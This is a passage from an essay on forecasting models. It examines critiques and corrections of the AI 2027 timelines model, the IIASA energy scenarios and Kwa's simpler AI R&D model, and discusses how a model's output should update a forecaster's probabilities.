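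Häfele and Rogner also tested one of Keepin's claims. He had calculated that in North America's low-growth scenario, nuclear power would disappear by 2030 if it cost 16% more and the limit on coal rose by 7%. When they reran the model with these changes, nuclear output in 2030 fell from an average of 491 gigawatts to 160, but did not disappear. They then discovered that Keepin's 7% referred to coal over the whole 50 years, and that he had raised the limit for 2030 alone by almost 40%.

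This shows that Keepin was wrong to call the change in coal minor. It is weaker evidence that the model did something he could not do by hand. When Häfele and Rogner ran the model with the coal figures he had actually used, only 17 gigawatts of nuclear power remained, so his calculation was nearly right.

Their remark about solved problems is a version of the argument from limited reasoning, and it is partly correct. With so many inputs, it is hard to predict which limits will determine the result. Keepin also had the published scenarios to compare with his own, so his success does not prove that anyone could have foreseen them. But the region's coal output equalled the limit year after year. The modellers could learn from the calculation that the region would mine all the coal they allowed, but they had estimated that amount themselves, so the argument's second premise fails for it.

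Most readers of the study, however, had never seen the limits, so they could learn what the modellers believed. But they might mistake those beliefs for discoveries made with the models. Keepin thought the project's size gave its conclusions extra authority.

A simple calculation can still be informative. The small uplift model is much simpler than the IIASA models, but its output of 21 months is not one of its inputs, and no single input determines it. A forecaster can check whether a model merely repeats an input by looking for the output among the numbers they entered.

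A restated opinion can also be accurate. *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* (Schrattenholzer, 1993), written by a member of the original team, compared the scenarios with what had happened by 1990 and with other forecasters' projections up to 2020. It found that the low-growth scenario had been close to actual energy use and that most of its later figures still looked reasonable. The scenario did worst on nuclear power, where its figure for 2020 was at least three times the typical projection made in the early 1990s. The team could not have used the models to tell that its estimates of total energy use were good and its expectations for nuclear power were not.

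### An unstated model is still a model

Critics of a forecasting model often recommend ignoring it. In 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model and argued that people should not popularise such forecasts, because readers might base serious decisions on them. Ma agreed with much of the technical criticism but not with this conclusion. Ma replied that people who ignore a bad model still act on some model, usually one they have never stated, such as the assumption that staying in one's current job is normally the right choice.

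This is a fair reply to complaints about wrong inputs or accumulated errors. It compares the model with what critics would otherwise rely on, as the inequality between V_model and V_guess does. But the explicit model may still be less accurate than an unstated judgement, particularly if that judgement draws on experience that nobody has managed to put into equations.

Other people can analyze an explicit model and find its mistakes, which they can't do with a hunch about 2050 or about breeder reactors. Cotra said in her notes which input she had studied least. IIASA published a 570-page volume about its models, and Häfele and Rogner pointed out that this documentation had been good enough for Keepin to carry out his analysis.

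Ma's reply is weaker against the other two complaints. A person who rejects a model's structure relies on other assumptions, but this gives them no reason to accept the model's. And if the output only restates its author's opinion, the explicit model is the same as the unstated one, though the computer program may make it seem more trustworthy than it is.

Ma is right, though, that distrust of a model does not justify carrying on as if nothing unusual will happen. Alexander makes a similar point about critics who concluded from "this forecast could be wrong" that "there is no need to worry". A forecast can be wrong in either direction, and the largest known error in Biological Anchors made its predicted date too late.

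## What AI timelines models revealed to their own authors

When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, it also released the code of its timelines model and offered to pay people who found fault with it. Two critics, Peter Johnson and titotal, ran the code and found that the model had consequences its authors had not noticed and, in some cases, did not believe. The authors later found more themselves.

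### The April 2025 model

The model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. This is a somewhat harder milestone than the automated coder. The model had two versions, and most of the argument was about the simpler one, which extends METR's time horizon trend in four steps.

1. **Start from present ability.** In early 2025 the best AI had a time horizon of about 15 minutes at an 80% success rate.
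2. **Choose how the time horizon grows.** The first doubling takes about 4.5 months. In *exponential* runs, every later doubling takes just as long. In *superexponential* runs, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Eli Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% chance, and gave 10% to growth that slows down.
3. **Find when the time horizon is long enough.** Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of 10 years. His co-author Nikola Jurkovic guessed a month and a half. The model then adds a few months for making the AI fast and cheap.
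4. **Shorten the wait**, because AI will help with AI research along the way.

In a Monte Carlo simulation with Lifland's inputs, the median date was August 2027.

### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

Johnson changed the first input so that AI could manage only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds. With that input, a superhuman coder ought to be extremely far away. The model's median moved to about 2035, but the single most likely date stayed around 2027.

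The cause is the same geometric series that made uplift infinite in the modified uplift model. When the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the series sums to 45 months, so the time horizon can double any number of times within that period. The table shows how long it takes to reach a 10-year time horizon, assuming 2,000 working hours per year and leaving out the fourth step.

| Starting time horizon | Doublings needed | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |
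|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 12.3 | 55 months | 33 months |
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 milliseconds | 32.2 | 145 months | 43 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

Changing the assumed present ability from 15 milliseconds to 4 hours, a factor of almost a million, moves the forecast date by seven and a half years under exponential growth and by less than one year under superexponential growth.

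Johnson also explained why this assumption affected the headline result so much. The authors thought the first doubling would probably take between 2.5 and 9 months, so the time horizon in most superexponential runs became infinite after 25 to 90 months, or sooner with the help from AI research. These runs made up about 45% of the total, so once they had finished, only another 5% of all runs had to finish to reach the median. Johnson thought the authors should have stated this assumption at the front of their forecast, rather than only in a table and an appendix.

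Lifland at first saw no problem, since medians of 2027 and 2035 are quite different. He then agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the time horizon started very low, and said he had not spent much time on how to implement superexponential growth.

titotal independently noticed that the date of the infinite time horizon does not depend on the starting point. In December 2025, Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their colleagues answered this in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They argued that if growth is superexponential, the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI is, not on the calendar. Anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling, so that it takes 4.5 months only once AI reaches 15 minutes. With a start at 15 milliseconds, the first doubling would then take two years, and the superhuman coder would be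 about 19 years away instead of 43 months.

This is a good answer about the starting point, but the finishing point has a similarly weak effect. Jurkovic's required time horizon was one-eightieth of Lifland's. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, that difference shifts the forecast by 28 months. In the superexponential runs it shifts the forecast by less than eight, because the last doublings are so quick. So two forecasters could disagree greatly about how good a superhuman coder has to be and still get similar dates. That is a legitimate consequence of superexponential growth, but someone who has carefully estimated the required time horizon may be surprised that it matters so little.

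The rate at which the doublings shorten does matter. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the limit is 90 months. At 10% it is 45 months, and at 15% it is 30. The original model fixed this rate at 10% with no uncertainty, although it had ranges for most other inputs.

METR's data were not enough to determine the number either. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to the 11 data points, and both fitted about equally well. One curve reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months for that year.

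Lifland later tested the assumption against his own intuitions. He wrote down estimates of difficulty before he knew what they implied, and learned from them, without new data, that the group's curve did not match what he thought. By his estimates, the curve speeds up too much at short time horizons compared with long ones. He looked for a better curve, found none as simple, and kept the old one with a slightly weaker effect, so that each doubling is 8% easier than the last.

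### Running the model backwards

titotal also ran the model into the past. In the fourth step, a *progress multiplier* measures how much faster AI research goes than it would without AI. The authors put it at about 1.1 in early 2025, and Lifland put it at 8.5 for a superhuman coder. The code filled in the values between, and by making time run backwards titotal could see what it implied for earlier years.

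For 2022, the code implied a multiplier of about 0.6. Since 1 means no help from AI, this would mean that AI tools had made research much slower. But Jurkovic, the code's author, had written that AI tools from 2022 to 2024 made progress on algorithms 3% to 30% faster.

The code interpolated incorrectly between 1.1 and 8.5. It multiplied the whole multiplier by a constant factor for each unit of progress, so the halfway value was √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06, and at early enough points the multiplier fell below 1. Lifland had meant to apply a constant factor only to the part above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5. The halfway value would then have been 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87, and the multiplier could never have fallen below 1. The small uplift model avoids this error by tracking uplift minus one.

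Correcting this one line of reasoning moved the median date nine months later. The authors had believed from the beginning that AI had helped a little in 2022 and that its help would grow to 8.5x, but they had not checked whether the program was consistent with both beliefs. In their reply, they say they would have seen the mistake if they had run the model backwards before publication.

To check the corrected version, the authors asked six people, including Lifland and Kokotajlo, to estimate how much each earlier generation of AI had sped up research, before comparing these estimates with the model's values for the past. The match was inexact but close enough, given how uncertain the estimates were. The past time horizons in the superexponential runs were also much closer to METR's data than before, which the authors attributed largely to luck.

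Johnson and titotal each received $500 for their critiques. After the resulting corrections and improvements, and a few smaller ones the forecasters made on their own, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Well after titotal's critique, the group found another bug, in a graph on the *AI 2027* website. They had drawn a curve of future time horizons separately from the model, intending each doubling to take 15% less time than the one before. Instead, the code applied the 15% to each doubling of the *logarithm* of the time horizon, which made the curve too high in 2025. When new OpenAI models scored close to the curve, Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander presented this as modest support for the scenario. A typical run of the actual model was lower for that year,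 so the results supported the scenario more strongly than they had claimed.

### Where five years went

In December 2025 the group replaced the model with a much larger one, the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. It calculates how quickly a leading AI company improves its software from the company's computing power and staff. Computing power and better software together make up effective compute, and the model uses the time horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute is needed to develop an automated coder.

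AI speeds up this process in stages. Until there is an automated coder, AI mostly helps researchers write code. In the next stage, AI gets better at *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. In the last stage, AI improves itself without people, quickly in some simulations and slowly in others.

To compare the two models, the authors set every input to Lifland's median and used each model to estimate when the superhuman coder would arrive. The old model gave January 2027 with superexponential growth in time horizons and September 2028 with exponential growth. The new model gave December 2031. Its median inputs also make time horizons grow superexponentially, so January 2027 is the closer comparison. The authors divided the difference of about five years as follows.

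| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | about 1 year |
| Less help from AI in AI research before the superhuman coder | about 2 years |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Treating computing power for experiments as an input to research | about 1 year |

The last change concerns the computing power needed for experiments, which the old model had left out. That model assumed that software progress depended on labour alone, so doubling the programmers' speed doubled the speed of progress. But faster programmers may just spend longer waiting for a free computer to run their experiments.

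Very little of the five years came from observing AI between April and December. The clearest case is about 0.6 years of the first row, which came from time horizons at the 80% success rate growing more slowly than the old median inputs predicted. The authors said that improving the modelling had changed their views more than the new evidence had.

### An assumption nobody had typed in

The two years in the second row come from the bug in the progress multiplier, a less optimistic method the authors chose for estimating how much AI helps before it can do all the coding, and an assumption they say they had not realised they were making.

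In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of software research and kept it doubled, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. This is true only if improvements never get harder to find, an assumption that is easy to miss because the result may sound like a restatement of "research goes twice as fast".

Suppose efficiency improvements do get harder, and each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. Efficiency starts at 1, and every unit of research adds 1 to it. A company doubles its research every year, doing 1 unit in the first year, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. Efficiency then also doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. Someone who sees only the efficiency figures could easily conclude that improvements are not getting harder, but the growth is steady only because the company keeps doubling its research.

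If AI doubles the company's research in every year, the company does 2 units in the first year, then 4, then 8. Efficiency goes from 1 to 3, then 7, then 15.

| Years | Without AI's help | With AI's help | With AI's help, as in the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 63 | 1,024 |

After five years, twice as much research has put the company slightly less than one year ahead. Growth is faster at first, but it soon falls back to almost one doubling a year because the company has used up the easier improvements. In the old model, the company would be five years ahead and gaining another year every year.

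The general form of this relation is

S′ = R × S^(1 − β),

where S is software efficiency, S′ is how fast it increases, and R is the amount of research. The number β measures how quickly improvements get harder. Dividing both sides by S shows that the growth rate, S′/S, equals R/S^β. If β is 0, the growth rate is simply proportional to research, which is what the old model amounted to. The table uses a β of 1. For any value above 0, a lasting doubling of research eventually raises efficiency by a factor of 2^(1/β) compared with what it would have been. This can be a large gain, for example 16-fold when β is 0.25, but it stops growing.

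The authors knew that ideas get harder to find, but the timelines model they published implied otherwise. Their companion model, published in April, covered what happens after the superhuman coder and had a parameter for diminishing returns to AI research. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which inspired many of their choices, also included diminishing returns.

Here the program did what the authors asked, unlike in the case of the progress multiplier bug, where it did not do what Lifland intended. The mistake was in the model's structure, which the authors had accepted without seeing everything it implied. A list of the inputs would not have exposed it, because nobody had entered "no diminishing returns" as an input. The argument's fourth premise, that the forecaster accepts the model's structure, is harder to satisfy than it looks, because someone can sincerely accept a set of equations and then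 reject them as soon as they understand a consequence.

It also means that the old model's date did not follow from its authors' beliefs taken together. They treated it as if it did, which gave them a mistaken view of their own beliefs as well as of AI.

### How far the authors themselves moved

The five-year shift was in a model's output, and the authors' own forecasts changed less. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) lists Kokotajlo and Lifland's median dates for artificial general intelligence, which they define as an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

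| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo shifted his timelines by two to three years and Lifland shifted his by three to four. Lifland's forecast for the coding milestones moved less, from 2030 for the superhuman coder to mid-2032 for the automated coder. He had never fully adopted the old model's dates, because he suspected the model contained mistakes.

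Some newspapers reported a bigger change of mind. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described 2027 in detail in *AI 2027* because they thought it was the most likely year. Their medians were later, they explained in a note added that November, because a distribution with a long tail of late dates has its median after its peak. According to the AI Futures Project, articles in the *Guardian* and elsewhere compared the old most likely year with the new median, or with the new model's output, and so mistook a difference between two statistics for a change of opinion.

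Lifland's column in the table shows how a faulty model can mislead a forecaster. In December 2024 he moved from 2035 to 2032, partly because early versions of the timelines model gave earlier dates than he expected. He moved to 2031 in April, when the two published versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. In July, corrections to the model contributed to a move back to 2033, and in November early results from the new model returned him to 2035. He was also influenced by AI doing better than he expected on a test of research engineering. But for much of a year, part of what he had newly learned from his model came from a bug and an assumption he did not hold, and nothing in the output distinguished it from a correct result.

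The same model moved Kokotajlo's forecast the other way. In February 2025 he changed it from 2027 to 2028, mainly because the more complicated version had convinced him that getting from good test results to useful work would take longer. A model whose dates fall between two forecasters' dates will bring their forecasts closer together whether or not it is right, so their agreement afterwards is little evidence that the model is right.

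### Eight parameters instead of thirty-three

In a model with 33 parameters it is hard to know which of them determine the result. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, had already written a summary of the AI Futures Model and found it very complex. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he built a version with eight parameters in about 15 hours. Its main equation is

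S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β).

S and β mean the same as before. L is human labour, C is computing power, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and α and ζ measure how much additional labour and computing power help. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so each of those tasks gets twice as much human labour when AI can do half of all tasks, and 100 times as much when AI can do 99%. A second equation makes f rise along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% without reaching it.

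In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of AI research tasks in 2032. Kwa chose several assumptions to be conservative. The model does not include time horizons, so they cannot grow superexponentially, and AI research always needs some people.

Kwa then varied each parameter in turn. The date depended mainly on β and on how much more effective compute it takes to automate additional tasks. It depended little on the *labour share*, the importance of labour relative to computing power, which may be surprising because AI speeds up research by replacing labour. Computing power in the model grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and the human workforce doubles each year. If automation also makes each worker's time go 30% further each year, effective labour grows 2.6-fold too. When both inputs grow at the same rate, their relative weights make no difference. In practice the rates differ somewhat, but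 both are high.

This is useful to know before spending a month estimating the labour share. It is also hard to see from the equation, where α and ζ look as important as β.

In the larger model, by contrast, changing one parameter can move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, according to Kwa. The parameter sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder, like the 10% shortening in the old model. Kokotajlo had noticed a smaller effect of this kind in December. When he replaced superexponential growth with exponential growth and kept his other inputs the same, the forecast moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, to match recent progress, it moved back to 2030.

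Kwa doubts that anyone can estimate this parameter well, because it is unclear what a very long time horizon means. He suggested using more direct measures, such as uplift. By August the AI Futures Project had come to a similar view. It was giving the most weight to a version of its model based on coding uplift, partly because people disagreed so strongly about how time horizons would grow.

Kwa concluded that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. But the two models are not independent, because he based his on the larger one. His parameter values are also educated guesses, taken partly from other timelines models. If all of these models share a mistaken assumption about research, a simpler version will produce the same wrong result. He also could not usefully test his model on the past, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

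### Back towards earlier dates

In 2026, evidence about the world moved the forecasts more than modelling did. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had improved its measurements, and new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, the figure used in the April 2025 model.

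The group also compared the *AI 2027* scenario itself with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each measurable quantity had moved compared with the scenario, and found that overall progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%. By July, more data had raised their preferred estimate to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project put the range at roughly 70% to 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in the middle of 2027. Some of the scenario's other predictions did worse. For example, it had China merging its AI projects by the middle of 2026, and the group saw no sign of this.

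One of the approximations the authors corrected in August had counted AI's help twice. Suppose that effective compute would grow tenfold a year if people worked alone, but that AI's help raises this to about 16-fold, which is 1.2 factors of ten instead of 1. Suppose also that time horizons double three times a year. Each doubling then takes 0.4 factors of ten. The old code assumed that current progress was the same as it would be without AI, so it would have calculated only 0.33 per doubling. Dividing the true growth of 1.2 by 0.33 gives 3.6 doublings a year instead of the observed three.

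The approximation was harmless when AI contributed almost nothing, but it got worse as AI improved. A model can therefore become wrong after its authors have checked it, even if nobody changes it.

In November the forecasts moved again, much further this time, because METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3x to 3x, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that if this is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all moved their forecasts to 2027. Until then, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

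### Did the corrections improve the forecast?

The authors now expect events in 2027 that their faulty April 2025 model also put in roughly that year. Their corrected December 2025 model, run with Lifland's median inputs, put even the arrival of the superhuman coder at the end of 2031. If the new forecasts are right, the corrections replaced a nearly correct date with one several years too late.

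The old equations could give a better date without being better equations. Nobody defends a progress multiplier of 0.6 for 2022, or the idea that doubling research doubles growth forever. But errors in opposite directions can cancel, so correcting only one of them may make the date less accurate.

The five years also included two kinds of change. Some corrected what the authors agreed were mistakes, such as the bug, the missing diminishing returns and the missing computing power for experiments. Others replaced one guess with another. The authors lowered their expectations for the growth of computing power and staff, which added about a year, but by August their colleague Brendan Halstead expected more investment than those projections allowed for. They assumed slower growth in time horizons, then had to raise the rate again within four months. They also lowered their estimate of how much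 AI would help before it could do all the coding and, judging by METR's figures, may have lowered it too far. Rebuilding a model usually involves both kinds of change at once, and the output doesn't show which kind moved the forecast.

The December model still gave a 9% chance that the superhuman coder would arrive before the old model's median date. The old model, by definition, gave this a 50% chance, so an arrival that early would be about five and a half times as likely under the old model as under the December model. It would be real evidence for the old model, but not enough to outweigh the known mistakes in the reasoning behind it.

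The corrections made the output a better account of what the authors believed. That is an improvement for someone who wants to know what their own assumptions imply, whatever happens in 2027. The authors learned more about whether their assumptions were accurate from METR's estimate than from any of their own revisions. Lifland and colleagues published the November forecast quickly because they considered it urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they think it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusion. Their forecast depends on how much AI is already speeding up research, the same quantity that the April 2025 code miscalculated and that its successor counted twice until August.

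## When a model's output should change a forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland never simply adopted their models' dates. Anyone who runs a model has to decide how much to change their forecast in response to its output, and logic alone doesn't determine the right amount.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a timelines model's inputs and structure are accurate enough for its date to be correct within a few months, and a 15% chance that the automated coder arrives before 2029. They then run the model, and it gives May 2028. If that date is correct within a few months, the automated coder arrives before 2029, so the second probability has to be at least as high as the first.

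A forecaster who holds both probabilities should be willing to make two bets that together lose at least 25 cents whatever happens. They would buy, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the model is right, and sell, for 15 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the automated coder arrives before 2029. These trades leave them down 25 cents. If the model is right, the coder arrives before 2029, so they collect a dollar and owe a dollar. If it is wrong, they collect nothing and may still owe a dollar.

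The forecasters could raise the 15%, lower the 40% or move both. They could also suspect a bug, which is sensible with a large program but not with a formula they can check by hand. The right choice depends on how the two judgements were related before the calculation.

| | Automated coder before 2029 | 2029 or later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| **Model wrong** | 5% | 55% | 60% |
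| **Total** | 15% | 85% | 100% |

The calculation shows that the 30% box is impossible. The simplest response is to strike it out and scale up the other three until they add to 100%. The chance that the model is right then falls from 40% to 14%, and the chance of an automated coder before 2029 rises only from 15% to 21%.

But this ignores the fact that the calculation could have gone the other way. If the model's date had been 2033, the 10% box would have been the impossible one. So the forecaster should ask how likely an early date was in each case. If the model is right and the automated coder arrives before 2029, the model had to give an early date. If the model is wrong, it could have given any date. Let r be the chance of an early date in that case, as the forecaster saw it beforehand. Then

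P(model right, given an early date) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.60 × r).

The chance of an early arrival if the model is wrong stays at 5/60, or about 8%.

| r | Model right | Automated coder before 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 45% |
| 50% | 25% | 31% |
| 100% | 14% | 21% |

In the table of prior beliefs, the forecaster gave a 25% chance that the model would produce an early date if it was right (10 out of 40). If they would have given a wrong model the same 25% chance, the early date is no evidence about whether the model is right. They should keep their 40% confidence in the model and triple their forecast from 15% to 45%. This suits a forecaster whose 15% was only a poor guess at what their own assumptions implied.

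A higher r fits a forecaster who has other reasons to expect a late arrival, such as experience of how slowly companies adopt new tools. They would expect a correct model to give a late date, so an early date lowers their confidence in the model. This is the opposite of what happened to Garber's physicist, who gained confidence in a theory by deriving a known fact from it.

### Reconciling judgements that conflict

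L. J. Savage complained in 1954 that the theory of probability reveals inconsistencies without showing how to remove them. He observed that people give up the opinions they are unsure of and keep the ones they are sure of, but he knew of no way to make "sure" precise.

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, tried to supply one. They compared a person's stated probabilities to a surveyor's measurements. A surveyor's recorded angles and distances never quite fit the laws of geometry, so the surveyor adjusts them until they do, and adjusts the least reliable ones most. Lindley and his co-authors treated probabilities the same way, looking for the consistent set that minimises the sum of the squared adjustments, each divided by the variance of the original judgement. To find out how reliable each judgement was, they asked the person for a range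 as well as a number.

The result for the 40% and the 15% depends on which is shakier.

| Typical error in the 40% | Typical error in the 15% | Both become |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 points | 27.5% |
| 20 points | 5 points | 16% |
| 5 points | 20 points | 39% |

The probability that the model is correct and the probability that the automated coder arrives before 2029 end up equal each time. That can't be quite right, because it means the coder has no chance of arriving before 2029 unless the model is correct. If the forecaster also keeps the 8% chance of an early arrival when the model is wrong, equal errors give a 25% chance that the model is correct and a 31% chance that the coder arrives before 2029.

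In one example, Lindley and colleagues considered the probability of an American energy crisis within ten years. A direct judgement gave 70%. An indirect estimate started from a 50% chance that someone would develop effective new methods of using solar energy. The probability of a crisis was 50% with those methods and 80% without them, which gave 65% overall. Reconciling the two estimates gave 67%.

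They also calculated how much more precise the 67% was than the original 70%, where precision is one divided by the variance. When the judgements were equally uncertain and their errors were independent, it was three times as precise. When the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the answer was still 67%, but it was only one and a half times as precise. So a second way of estimating the same quantity may hardly change the forecast, and how much confidence it adds depends on whether the two estimates are likely to be wrong together.

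A practical weakness of the method is that forecasters have to state the size of their errors and the correlations between them, and people who can't make their probabilities consistent may not be good at this either. Lindley and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty but replied that someone who is careless at first can often do better on reflection, with pencil and paper.

### Treating the output as evidence

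An alternative is to treat a stated probability as a reading from an instrument. In another example from Lindley and colleagues, a listener thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not, then hears a forecaster put the chance at 67%. Given the skill they assumed for the forecaster, the listener should move to 75%, higher than the forecaster's own number, because the forecaster gives numbers that high much more often before rain than before dry weather. If a forecaster always said 60% before rain and 40% before a dry day, a listener who heard 60% could be certain of rain.

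A timelines model can be an instrument in the same sense. The strength of the evidence from an early date depends on how much more often the model would give one if the automated coder were coming soon than if it weren't. A model that would give 2028 whatever the truth is provides no evidence, even if 2028 turns out to be correct.

Nickerson and Boyd (1980), in *The Use and Value of Models in Decision Analysis*, proposed valuing a model like any other source of information, by how much it improves a decision on average. Suppose a foundation must choose between a programme that suits the early arrival of an automated coder and one that suits a late arrival. Running a model will shift the comparison between the programmes by six points, and either direction is equally likely.

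If the programmes look equally good before modelling, the foundation picks the one the model ranks higher and gains three points on average. If one programme starts four points ahead, the model's result will put it either ten points ahead or two behind. The foundation changes its choice only if that programme falls behind, so the average gain is one point. If the programme starts eight points ahead, no result from the model would change the choice, and the gain is zero. Nickerson and Boyd found that, under certain conditions, modelling is most valuable when the options look equally good in advance. A result can therefore be surprising and good evidence but still have no value to the person deciding.

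To use an output as evidence, a forecaster needs some view of how the model relates to the world. *Reified Bayesian Modelling and Inference* discusses this for computer models of oil reservoirs, which engineers use to forecast production. It concludes that they need an explicit set of probabilities linking the model's runs to the real reservoir, except perhaps when the model is perfect and they have plenty of error-free data. The simplest link is an equation:

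actual date = model's date + discrepancy.

A weather service can estimate the size and direction of its discrepancies from thousands of past forecasts. AI forecasters have no such record for the automated coder, so they have to judge this term too.

### Two adjustments in December 2025

When the AI Futures Project released its large model in December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland each explained how they got from its output to their own forecast.

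Kokotajlo noticed that the model's dates were later than his intuition suggested. He thought his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model. He did not trust the model very much, but he trusted no other single method more. He still gave some weight to a feeling that the automated coder could not be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five.

He settled on 2030, a year later than the model's 2029 and further still from his own intuition, partly because he suspected that the recent burst of progress would not last. Since 2024, companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, but they could not keep expanding it so fast once it took up most of their computing power. He also wanted to err on the side of caution. He then widened the distribution in both directions, leaving a 6% chance that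 artificial general intelligence would not arrive by 2050.

Lifland set his median at the middle of 2032, compared with the model's late 2030, and his 90th percentile at 2085, compared with the model's 2062. He gave two main reasons. The model assumed that progress on training data would keep pace with progress on algorithms, and he thought data might slow AI progress. He also expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. He had made the same allowance for the April 2025 model, moving from its forecast of December 2028 to 2030, and by December he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

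If a model's unknown mistakes are as likely to make its date too early as too late, allowing for them should widen a forecast without moving its median much. Suppose the model predicts a wait of five years, and correcting its undiscovered errors is equally likely to double or halve that. The possible waits, ten years and two and a half, average 6.25 years, but the chance of waiting more than five years is still one half. To move the median later, Lifland needed to think that undiscovered mistakes more often make a date too early.

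The model may predict progress that is too fast. Halstead points out that real AI research has many more steps than the model does, and any of them could cause a delay. But the model also leaves out some things that would speed progress up, such as AI that helps design and produce chips. Lifland shortened his forecast of what happens after the automated coder for this reason. His evidence about the direction of a model's errors came mainly from one earlier model, and the largest error in Biological Anchors went the other way.

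If the group's November 2026 forecasts are right, both men adjusted in the wrong direction, though one case can't show that the adjustments were unreasonable at the time. An allowance for "unknown unknowns" is itself a forecast, with no calculation behind it. That allowance and the worry about data together moved Lifland's date by about a year and a half.

Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model. In August 2026, however, a reader pointed out that their forecasts were still about as far apart as ever, even though Kokotajlo's median for an AI better than top experts was less than two and a half years away. Lifland found this somewhat concerning, and Kokotajlo said it was causing him "angst". Since they use the same equations, the difference must come from their inputs and the adjustments they make afterwards.

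### Inputs chosen to suit the answer

A model can't correct a forecaster's direct judgement if that judgement determined the inputs. In the small uplift model, going from 2x to 20x takes 4.25 doublings. Someone who feels that the automated coder is 100 months away can divide 100 by 4.25, enter the result as a doubling time of 23.5 months, and get 100 months back as the output.

Few people would deliberately choose inputs to get the answer they want, but it is easy to do a milder version of this without noticing. With a doubling time of four or six months and a milestone of 20x or 50x, the wait is 17, 22, 25 or 34 months, and all four combinations are defensible. A forecaster who expects a short wait may keep the first combination they try if it gives 17 months, but reconsider the milestone if it gives 34. A forecaster who expects a long wait will do the reverse, and both will believe that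 a calculation has supported them.

Changing an input after seeing the output can sometimes be reasonable. The forecaster with the 40% and the 15% may be right to lose confidence in the model because of the date it gives. But if they then replace an input to get a later date, they can't count that date as further support for their view, because they chose the input to fit that view.

One reader of Scott Alexander's essay on Biological Anchors suspected that something like this had happened in Cotra's report. Her figure for algorithmic progress was far too low, but the reader wondered whether a better figure would have changed the result. Social pressure might have more or less fixed a respectable answer in advance, and Cotra would have adjusted other inputs to get back to it. The reader was suggesting ordinary motivated reasoning, not deliberate deception. As evidence, the reader noted that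 Cotra's later shift to earlier dates was in the same direction as opinion around her. She had attributed the change largely to thinking and talking with people, and much less to events.

Alexander replied that he had taken the idea seriously but believed it less after looking into the details. Only one study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra was writing, so she had little freedom to choose another number. Even if she had rounded its estimate up instead of down, her date would still have been much too late. Most of her other inputs were roughly correct, which would be surprising if she had adjusted them to produce a particular date.

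The reader answered that Cotra's later revision listed about five changes that brought the date forward, and none of them was simply a higher figure for algorithmic progress. Reasonable adjustments to the model could therefore have given earlier dates. But the reader conceded that the suspicion is very hard to disprove, and that Cotra's revision came before the release of ChatGPT, when opinion shifted most.

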